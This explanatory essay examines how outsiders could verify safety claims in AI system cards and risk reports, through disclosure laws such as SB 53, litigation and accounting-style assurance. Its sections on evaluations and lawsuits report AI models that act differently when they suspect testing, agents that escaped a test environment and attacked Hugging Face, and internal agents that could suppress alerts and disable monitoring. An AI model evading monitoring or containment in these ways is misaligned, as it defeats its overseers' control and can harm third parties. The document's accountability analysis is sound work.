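# Checking the Safety Claims in AI Model Cards and System Cards

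## Safety narratives in model documentation and what assurance means

AI developers publish documents alongside their models, usually called model cards, system cards or risk reports, that describe what a model can do, how the company tested it, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. These documents contain plenty of numbers, but much of what a reader needs in order to trust a model is prose, such as an account of a test, a description of a safeguard or a judgement that some danger is small. The company that built the model writes most of this prose, and usually nobody audits it. How outsiders could check it depends somewhat on the type of document, but more on the type of statement.

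### Model cards, system cards and risk reports

The model card came first. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a record of one or two pages accompany any trained machine-learning model, much as a datasheet accompanies an electronic component. The team, nearly all of them at Google, had in mind commercial face-analysis systems that made more errors on darker-skinned women, a problem researchers exposed only after companies had put the systems into use. The proposed card therefore breaks test results down by group. It has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may change performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. In one worked example, a smile detector wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than it did other people.

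Mitchell and colleagues intended these cards for many readers, including engineers, policymakers, and people who might use a card to seek a remedy after a model harmed them. They acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and they named third-party auditing among the tools that should be used alongside cards.

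Companies usually deploy a model with filters, tools, access rules and monitoring, and a system card describes the whole system. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), cites a February 2022 post by Meta for the idea. Meta's example was an image classifier that might be used in one system to flag harmful content and in another to recommend posts. The difference between a model and a system can determine whether a safety claim is true. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model in two configurations, and only Fable, the one for general use, has extra safeguards against certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. A statement about what "the model" refuses could therefore be true of only one configuration.

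System cards have also outgrown the two-page format. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). Mowshowitz, who reads these documents for a living, admitted to skipping parts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on refusals, health advice, hallucination, alignment and dangerous capabilities, with separate sections for tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a private evaluator.

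Model cards and system cards have grown longer but are still not comparable. NTIA pointed out that Meta's card for its first LLaMA model listed its training data by source, with percentages, while the Llama 2 card mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. A reader of the Llama 2 card cannot tell whether Meta was hiding something or had nothing more to report.

Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, and some revise it afterwards. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a benchmark score that changed by a tenth of a point. It also shows that Anthropic narrowed a commitment about "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models", to match what it had promised in an earlier card. For a few days, the published card had stated a broader promise than the company had made.

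Risk reports are newer than model and system cards, and companies use them to argue a case. In February 2026, Anthropic published its first risk report under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. The report was meant to evaluate how much catastrophic risk the company's systems pose, given their capabilities and the measures that contain them. A risk report describes a company's position at a given date, so it ages differently from a card. The August 2026 edition, for example, covers events up to July 15, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

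The public and reviewers may also read different versions of a risk report. For its 2025 pilot, Anthropic removed passages from the public version because they would aid misuse or expose commercial secrets. It showed the full text to an internal review team and to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and asked both whether the cuts were appropriate. METR (2026) later reviewed one section of the February report. Since April 2026, Anthropic's own rules have allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, to request an outside review of a risk report. The Trust did not request one for the August edition.

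### Evaluation, verification, audit and assurance

"Independently evaluated" and "independently audited" sound alike but mean different things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of definitions that is useful whether or not one accepts the paper's case for outside audits of the leading AI companies. Some of its 48 authors work at organisations that already assess those companies, including METR and Apollo Research.

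Evaluation, as they define it, is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification is the narrower activity of confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. For example, a company evaluates its model by sending it harmful requests and counting the refusals, and an outsider who obtains the transcripts and recounts them is verifying the result. Assessment covers either activity or both, however informal, so it includes a member of the public experimenting with the model over a weekend through an ordinary account.

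In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor of frontier AI (general-purpose systems no more than about a year behind the best available) must be a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information.

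The purpose of an audit is to provide assurance. Assurance is a conclusion about a statement, reached by someone other than its author using evidence and stated criteria, that gives readers better grounds for confidence in the statement. Accountants distinguish two degrees of assurance, limited and reasonable, and Brundage and colleagues propose extending these to four AI Assurance Levels. Running more tests adds evidence, but under this definition a company still cannot assure its own card, because readers have only the company's word for that evidence.

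Assurance therefore involves three parties. The company makes the statement, knows most about the facts and has a product to sell. The assessor may have no product to sell, but sees only what the company agrees to show. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. The reader, who may be a customer, an insurer, a regulator or someone who never chose to use the system, has to act on the least information.

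Sometimes one party has two of these roles. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) sets out a scheme in which a supplier and a government customer fill in a system card together. The finished card serves as the assurance case, the central file of evidence that the system meets requirements. The customer is both reader and assessor, and it can write disclosure duties into the contract and train staff to judge the answers. Members of the public reading a 319-page PDF can do neither, so they need a separate assessor whom they have reason to believe.

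That assessor needs criteria for judging whether a statement is true, complete and not misleading. Brundage and colleagues treat a meaningful set of safety and security standards as a precondition for auditing. At present the company often writes the threshold, runs the test and rules on the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists tests under the threshold they inform, and in a passage that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI itself determined that one of the two models meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement and the other does not. A threshold can also be too vague to check. Anthropic decided in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second biology threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher score would have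 reversed it, a problem an auditor would share.

Criteria are useful only if there is evidence to judge against them. Powell and Oswald wanted separate guidance on what evidence is robust enough to include in the card, and reviewers with the technical, ethical and legal skills to assess it. What counts as evidence differs a great deal from one sentence in a card to the next.

### An invented specimen

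The following passage is invented. It compresses the safety narrative of a system card into four sentences.

> The model refused 96% of 500 harmful requests. Outside experts judged that it gave novices limited help. Safeguards are active at launch. We judge the risk to be low.

Real cards contain statements similar to all four. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic compares the model's rate of harmless responses with its predecessor's and judges that certain failings limit the model's ability to replace scarce human expertise. It also says that it is deploying the model with expanded biological safeguards and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) is low.

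The refusal rate is a measurement that anyone with the same model, the same 500 requests and the same scoring rule could repeat. The reported figure is false if the model refused fewer than 480 of the requests, or if the scorer counted half-answers as refusals when the rule did not allow it. A rerun that returned 95% would prove little. If the requests are a random sample from a larger pool, sampling error alone means the rate for that pool could be anywhere from about 94% to 97%.

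A 96% refusal rate can be accurate and still mislead. If 25 of the 500 requests concerned biological weapons and the model answered 20 of those while refusing everything else, the refusal rate would still be 96%. If each harmful request instead had an independent 4% chance of success, someone who tried 20 of them would have about a 56% chance of getting at least one answer. The rate also depends on the kind of request. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra separately on challenging prompts, on fixed jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals) and on jailbreaks that unfold over several turns, and a single percentage could come from any of these tests. Opus 5.5's harmless-response rate on single requests was only slightly below its predecessor's, but when Anthropic tested it as an agent, without the extra safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model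 compared.

The model may also have recognised the test. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. It conceded that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Rerunning the test exactly would reproduce this problem along with the score.

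The experts' verdict is a judgement, so repeating the assessment would mean convening people again. The company's statement that independent experts reached this verdict is false if the experts worked for the company, if they concluded something else, or if the company left out a dissent that changed the overall finding. The statement can be true even if the experts were wrong, because it reports only what they thought.

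A company has a lot of room in deciding what to call "limited". The Mythos 5.2 card, as thezvi quotes it, describes a bacteriophage exercise in which 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The company could truthfully write "most participants found the model indispensable" or "the model's help remained limited", and readers would come away with opposite impressions. Because the participants included expert teams, the exercise could not settle how much a novice would gain. The experts may also have used a different checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) from the one released. METR tested an early version related to Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. That difference makes METR's test more cautious, but readers need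 to know about it, because in another test the released model could just as easily be the stronger one.

**The claim about safeguards** is about how the system was operated. Server logs, configuration records and staff interviews can provide direct evidence for or against it, while a refusal test provides only indirect evidence. The claim is false if the filters were off at launch, and misleading if they were on for only some traffic and the reader assumes they covered all of it.

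When Anthropic introduced version 3 of its policy in February 2026, it wrote that it had activated its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter tier of protection, for relevant models in May 2025. Its August risk report then disclosed a gap in them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the company's human-feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had activated the safeguards, but the gap was still open when it said so in February, and no outsider could have found it by testing the public product. Readers also can't tell from the word "active" how much a filter catches. The safeguards are active in both Fable 5.1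 and Fable 5.2, but Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2. It maintains that the safeguards are equally robust.

**The judgement that risk is low** is an overall conclusion that no single observation can refute. In the narrow sense, it is false if the company does not believe it, for instance because its own safety staff reached a different conclusion and management overrode them without saying so. In a wider sense, it fails if the evidence does not support it when judged against stated criteria. Without such criteria, readers cannot test whether it fails in this wider sense.

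A risk rating of "low" can mislead readers about scope, date or scale even when the company believes it. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, Anthropic said it had assessed Fable 5 as posing "very low" alignment risk. In its August risk report, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February. These statements need not conflict, since the first concerned a single model and the second covered several. But readers can't tell from the two labels alone how much higher the risk is. The rating also depends on the statements that precede it. If the safeguards were off for a large group of users, the reported refusal rate could still be accurate, but the "low" rating would lose much of its support.

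People who want safety narratives checked disagree about how to do it. Some favor public disclosure backed by law, with penalties for companies that make false or misleading statements. Others want an independent auditor to examine the company's records against agreed criteria and publish an opinion, as accountants do for financial statements. A third group would give specialists confidential access to the developer's full argument and let them publish where they agree and disagree. Many researchers would rather rerun the evaluations to see whether they get the same results. A final group wants to use cryptography and secure hardware to prove which model the developer tested, which test it used, and what the results were.

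## The case for public disclosure backed by legal penalties

Supporters of disclosure laws argue that developers, who train their models and spend weeks trying to break them, understand the models' failings better than any official does. Testing methods also change quickly, so detailed rules written today could lock in tests that soon measure nothing useful. Supporters therefore want the state to make companies publish their safety practices and results, let them choose their own methods, and punish them if what they publish is false.

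*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an evidence dilemma for officials, who may entrench policies that do not work if they act too early and may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. Disclosure eases the dilemma because it produces evidence for later rules. Under the "trust but verify" approach, which dates from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), companies design their own risk controls and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

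One of the Carnegie writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports under the law the Carnegie team was writing about.

A published statement also has a date and fixed wording. Rivals, journalists and employees can compare it with other companies' statements and with what the company does later. For example, anyone can now compare Anthropic's February 2026 statement about its biological safeguards with its August account of the gap in them. If Anthropic had given the February assurance privately to a regulator, the public could not make that comparison.

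### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

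SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of the model's weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The company decides what to promise on each topic and can later change its promises, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. It must keep each promise while it is in force, so commitments that used to be voluntary are now legally binding.

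A developer must also publish a transparency report each time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. The developer does not have to publish its test questions, transcripts or scoring rules, and if no outsider tested the model, it can comply by saying so.

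SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Much of a typical system card therefore falls outside the law, including anything on hallucination or ordinary health advice.

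No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Both bans cover statements outside the required documents, so a chief executive's remarks in an interview could count. Neither ban applies to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A statement by an honest executive who never checked the facts might meet only the first condition.

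A developer may cut passages from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This record-keeping requirement does not cover the transcripts and logs behind a published figure, which an investigator would need as much as the redacted text.

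Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. According to a California State Assembly analysis from September 2025, legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk violates SB 53 but cannot be fined under it.

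An employee may be the Attorney General's best chance of catching a lie. SB 53 forbids companies to retaliate against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees. Otherwise, the law relies more on trust than on verification, and it gives no agency the routine job of checking transparency reports as they come out. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had included third-party audits in an earlier bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), but SB 53 does not include them. Singer and colleagues support the law but also want California to build up its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

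### New York and the European Union

SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and lets the state's attorney general sue over false statements, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's office, which announced her signature in December 2025. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to assess large developers, so state officials will be responsible for reading what the developers publish.

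The European Union relies less on public readers and more on officials, who can check a company's claims against evidence the public can't see. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include giving a misleading answer to a request for information.

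Much of the evidence stays private, however. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice send their safety reports to the Commission's AI Office and must publish summaries only in some circumstances. A European official may therefore know that a company's claim is weak while the public has never seen the claim. Californians can read the claim, but no official there has the regular job of checking the evidence behind it. The two systems would work better together, because an official could test the same claims that outsiders had already compared.

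### Complaints and lawsuits so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The group read the framework as requiring special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage of safety research, for any model with that rating. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

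OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had explained its meaning in the system card. Based on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, it believed that the model lacked this autonomy, though it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the same documents unambiguous. The Midas Project added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

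The episode supports the case for disclosure up to a point. A small group with no special access compared two public documents and found an apparent contradiction within days, and OpenAI then had to explain itself in public. The legal question would still be hard, because OpenAI had written both the rule and the explanation of the rule. If OpenAI did break its framework, good faith might not protect it, since the good-faith exception covers statements and SB 53 penalizes a breach of the framework separately. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced any outcome by mid-November 2026.

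The larger case followed an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs for several weeks that agents had already escaped. Server logs and staff messages could help prove or refute this accusation that the company made false statements about its safeguards.

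The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state does not need SB 53 to challenge a deceptive safety claim. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, along with court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court had ruled on any of this at the time of that report. OpenAI's spokesman complained that the state had singled the company out over a problem common to every major lab, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the incident.

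Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The state's attorney general accused them of concealing serious risks in ChatGPT and suppressing internal safety warnings, Fortune (2026) reported. That suit and those of several other states deal mainly with harm to the chatbot's users, some of them children, so they test a system card's claims about weapons or loss of control only indirectly, if at all. No court appears to have ruled yet that a safety statement in a system card was false.

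An investigation brings out facts that documents leave out. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI still has not answered "detailed questions," according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, and SB 53 requires a public report only when a company releases a model. Summaries of risks from internal use go to the state confidentially. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI itself has asked the state to close part of this gap by requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

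Lawsuits may also lead companies to disclose less. The Attorney General's complaint cites OpenAI's own October report that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that precise, candid statements carry more legal risk than vague ones. SB 53 limits this effect by requiring summaries of assessments and results, but it does not specify how detailed a summary must be.

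### What readers can establish from documents alone

A disclosure law deals well with companies that leave out a required document or result, because outsiders can easily see that it is missing. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the documents of seven developers. Anthropic's card for its Claude 4 models was 122 pages long, while Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17. The institute found no relevant card for xAI's Grok 3, and no safety evaluations in DeepSeek's 22-page report on R1. Meta's card for Llama 4 mentioned expert-designed tests for chemical and biological dangers but gave no details or numerical results.

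However, the institute graded the amount of detail, and a detailed account can be wrong. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined individual claims. It rated the verifiability of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale based on OECD principles. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that benchmarks language models. Of these claims, 38.1% were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated and the rest fell in between. Safety claims scored worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

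Mahule estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the data to see how much the result varies. The interval for the share of well-supported claims was 33.5% to 42.8%, about as wide as one would expect if the 412 claims were unrelated. Claims from the same card probably resemble one another, so the real uncertainty may be larger. The sample also limits what we can conclude about the biggest companies. Hugging Face hosts cards from all kinds of developers, and the HELM reports come from a benchmarking project, so a 300-page system card from OpenAI or Anthropic might do better or worse. An unsubstantiated claim may also still be true, because a developer may have run an excellent test and described it in one careless line.

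In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports that developers published at release with 183 later sources, 152 of them entirely from third parties. They scored how well these covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour behind data and moderation. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and on bias and environmental impact it had declined over time. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

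The comparison is a little unfair to developers. Reuel and colleagues searched company websites for everything from technical reports to press releases, but accepted only peer-reviewed papers from outside researchers. They also excluded joint evaluations with groups such as METR from their statistics, because those mostly concern other subjects, such as biosecurity. We can therefore learn little from their figures about how well companies report catastrophic risk, the subject of SB 53.

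Only the developer can state some facts with authority, such as where the training data came from and what the infrastructure cost. In interviews, developers told the researchers that they often gave such disclosures low priority unless a customer's decision or a regulation depended on them. This is probably the best evidence for a legal duty to publish, since outside testing cannot recover a fact that only the company has. It also suggests that companies will publish what the law requires and not much more.

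### The specimen in court

A judge would treat the four invented sentences from the previous section very differently. Suppose a large developer published them, they all concerned biological weapons, and California sued under SB 53. The state could use its investigative powers to obtain records that no reader of the card has.

The sentence "The model refused 96% of 500 harmful requests" is easy to test if the company kept the transcripts. If the model refused only 400, the sentence is false, and the error is almost certainly large enough to matter. If it refused 475, or 95%, the sentence is still false, but few judges would call the error material. The state could also argue that an accurate figure was misleading, for example if the company had dropped the hardest requests after seeing the results and didn't disclose it.

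A court could partly check the claim that "outside experts judged that it gave novices limited help" by looking at who employed the experts and what they wrote. The word "limited" is harder to check. If the experts used it themselves, the company can show that it reported their judgment faithfully, even if another panel would have been alarmed by the same results. If the experts wrote "substantial" and the company changed it to "limited", the state has a strong case.

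A court would have the most evidence on the safeguards sentence, because the company's own records would show whether the filters were running. The good-faith exception would then matter a great deal, and the gap in Anthropic's biological filters illustrates why. A company that did not know about such a gap may have spoken in good faith, but a judge would also have to decide whether it was reasonable to call the safeguards active without checking every route to the model.

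**"We judge the risk to be low"** would be hard to penalize in most cases. The state might win if it found internal messages in which the company's leaders called the risk high. Without such messages, the company can answer that it holds the opinion honestly and had reasons for it. SB 53 defines the size of a catastrophe in deaths, injuries and dollars, but it gives no probability above which a developer must stop calling the risk low.

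## The case for an auditor's opinion

A court judges a safety statement only after people have relied on it, and it may have no standard for deciding whether a risk is "low". Supporters of auditing want an independent professional to settle on standards beforehand, examine the company's records and publish a conclusion about what the company has written. Company accounts are already audited this way. Accountants also give opinions on documents that are mostly prose, such as sustainability reports, using a written method that AI auditors could borrow.

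The method comes from ISAE 3000 (Revised), the international standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote the standard in general terms. For sustainability reports and similar documents, accountants can also consult the IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2021), which is more than 140 pages long and has a chapter on statements made in words. The guidance is optional, but an accountant who claims to follow ISAE 3000 has to meet all of the standard's requirements.

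### How accountants check prose

An accountant can't accept the job as an assurance engagement unless suitable criteria exist and readers can see them. Criteria are suitable if they are relevant to readers' decisions, complete, understandable, neutral between good and bad news, and reliable, meaning different assessors would get reasonably similar results. A company may write its own criteria, as long as they don't produce misleading statements.

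Official criteria can fail this test too. In one of the IAASB's examples, a health regulator makes hospitals report the percentage of patients who received "an appropriate care package" within seven days of discharge. The regulator developed the measure through an open process, but an accountant couldn't use it because the regulator never defined "appropriate" or said whether to count calendar days or 24-hour periods.

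Claims in prose are more often too vague to check than numbers are. The IAASB contrasts "We bought a factory in Canada", which an accountant can check, with "Our impact on the environment is minimal", which different people will interpret differently. A company can make a vague claim checkable by defining its terms. For example, a company that claims to produce healthy food for children might define "healthy" as containing less than a certain amount of salt and sugar per 100 grams. The accountant would then ask whether that definition departs from international norms, and whether the company also makes unhealthy food that it hasn't mentioned. If the company won't define the claim, it can delete it or clearly mark it as outside the accountant's work. The accountant still has to read the marked passages in case they contradict the rest of the report.

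Confidential information raises a similar problem. The IAASB would ordinarily treat leaving it out as a misstatement unless the criteria allow it, and criteria that allow it may be too incomplete to use. One exception is the very rare case in which disclosure would do more harm than good. AI companies have a strong argument for that exception when they leave out the details of a biological weapons test, but a much weaker one when they leave out something embarrassing.

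A company may ask for assurance on only part of a report, but it generally can't pick only the parts that are easy to assure or that make it look good. The IAASB gives the example of a company with a water-saving programme at three sites. Consumption rises at one site, and the company asks the accountant to leave that site out while it investigates. The accountant should probably refuse, because readers want to know where the programme failed as well as where it worked. By the same reasoning, an AI company couldn't ask for an opinion on how its model handles single harmful requests and leave out the tests in which the model did much worse as an agent.

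After accepting the work, the accountant can break the text into assertions, the claims that a company makes openly or by implication. If a company says its emissions rose because it acquired a plant, it openly asserts the rise, the acquisition and the link between them. It also implies that it counted all the gases from all its sites, converted them correctly and put them in the right year. ISAE 3000 doesn't require accountants to list assertions, but doing so helps them see the different ways a single sentence could be wrong.

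The accountant must also decide how serious an error has to be before it matters. In a financial audit, the accountant normally starts with a sum of money. There is no such sum for prose, so the accountant asks whether an error could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's intended readers. Some readers tolerate less error than others, and the accountant may need to go by the least tolerant group. The IAASB, for instance, expects people to tolerate less error about food or drug safety than about the recycling of harmless waste.

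Even for numbers, size alone doesn't determine whether an error is material. The IAASB describes a chief executive whose bonus depends on a customer satisfaction score of at least 75%. The company reports 77%, but the true score is 74%. The error is probably material because it hides a missed target. If the target had been 90%, the same error might not be material, because the reported score would also have missed the target.

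Capability thresholds in AI work similarly. Suppose a company must add safeguards once a model scores 75% on a biology test. Reporting 73% instead of 76% would be a serious error, while reporting 30% instead of 33% probably would not. Percentages are also a poor guide for very small counts, such as deaths at work, and would be equally poor for the number of times a model escaped from a test environment.

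An accountant is more likely to treat an error as material if the company made it deliberately or refuses to correct it. Unavoidable uncertainty is not an error if the company discloses it. A company can report emissions it knows only to within 5%, and an AI developer could likewise report a refusal rate with its margin of error.

IAASB wants accountants to examine words as rigorously as numbers. They may split a long passage into sentences, draw a box around each important claim and link it to the evidence in their working papers. The company's own files may not be enough evidence. In another of IAASB's examples, a foreign subsidiary emails its parent company to say that a spill of hazardous sludge was minor and that staff have cleaned it up, and the parent bases its report on the email. An accountant would look for better evidence, such as an inspection record from the local environment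 agency. Accountants may also have to test who can enter or change data in the company's systems, because a report drawn from a database repeats any mistakes in it.

At the end, the accountant lists the errors that the company hasn't corrected. Errors in prose include omissions, superlatives, sweeping conclusions from selected facts, and vague wording for something the company could have stated precisely. For example, a company may truthfully write that a number has doubled without mentioning that it was tiny to begin with. The accountant can't add up such errors like sums of money, so the IAASB suggests grouping them by subject and then looking at their direction. If every small error makes the company look better, the report as a whole may mislead readers even though no single error would.

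This is probably the most useful part of the method for system cards. A company could give a false picture over 300 pages without writing a false sentence if it always chose the more reassuring of two accurate summaries, as it could with the bacteriophage exercise in the Mythos 5.2 card. An auditor who followed the IAASB's advice would have grounds to object.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

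The accountant's conclusion gives either reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance is a positive opinion that the company has prepared the information in accordance with the criteria in all material respects. With limited assurance, the accountant reports only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest otherwise, so the company may still have departed from the criteria in ways the accountant did not find.

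The wording reflects how thoroughly the accountant checked. For limited assurance, the accountant considers how the company prepared the information, identifies where a material error is likely and concentrates on those areas, sometimes mainly by asking questions and checking whether the figures look plausible. For reasonable assurance, the accountant must also study the relevant internal controls, judge whether they are well designed and confirm that the company has put them in place.

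The IAASB's sample report shows how much limited assurance can leave out. The accountant visits four of a company's twenty factories and asks about controls without testing whether they work. The accountant also reviews the company's methods for making estimates but doesn't test the data behind them. Limited assurance carries a greater risk of missing a material error, but the threshold for materiality is the same at both levels of assurance because readers need the same information either way.

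Readers can easily mistake a limited assurance report for the more thorough kind because it often describes the accountant's work in more detail than a reasonable assurance report does, as the IAASB acknowledges. Limited assurance also covers a wide range of confidence, from slightly more than inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance, so two limited assurance reports with identical conclusions could reflect very different amounts of work.

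An auditor can give both levels of assurance in one document. It could give reasonable assurance that a company's safety filters were running, for example, and limited assurance on the company's account of an expert panel. If the company refuses to correct a material error, the auditor gives a qualified conclusion, which approves everything "except for" the error, or an adverse one if the error affects the whole report. An auditor who can't get enough evidence has to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. The company can't avoid this by switching to limited assurance halfway through.

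A judgement that risk is low is partly a prediction, and accountants can assure predictions only indirectly. When an oil company announces that it will reach net zero emissions by 2050, no accountant can get evidence that it will. The accountant can check that the target exists, that the company's leaders intend to pursue it and that they have a reasonable basis for it, such as committed finance and construction plans. An auditor could similarly check whether an AI company's leaders believe what their risk report says and whether the company's internal evidence supports their assumptions, but couldn't assure readers that a catastrophe won't happen.

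ISSA 5000 is replacing ISAE 3000 as the standard for assurance of sustainability reports. IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* covers any sustainability topic and reports prepared under different frameworks. IAASB issued it in November 2024, and it applies to reporting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, according to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ Relevant to European Union* (2025). For a company whose financial year starts in January, it first applies to the 2027 report, which would normally appear in 2028. Accountants may adopt it earlier. IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) contains eight sample conclusions written by IAASB staff, some clean and some modified.

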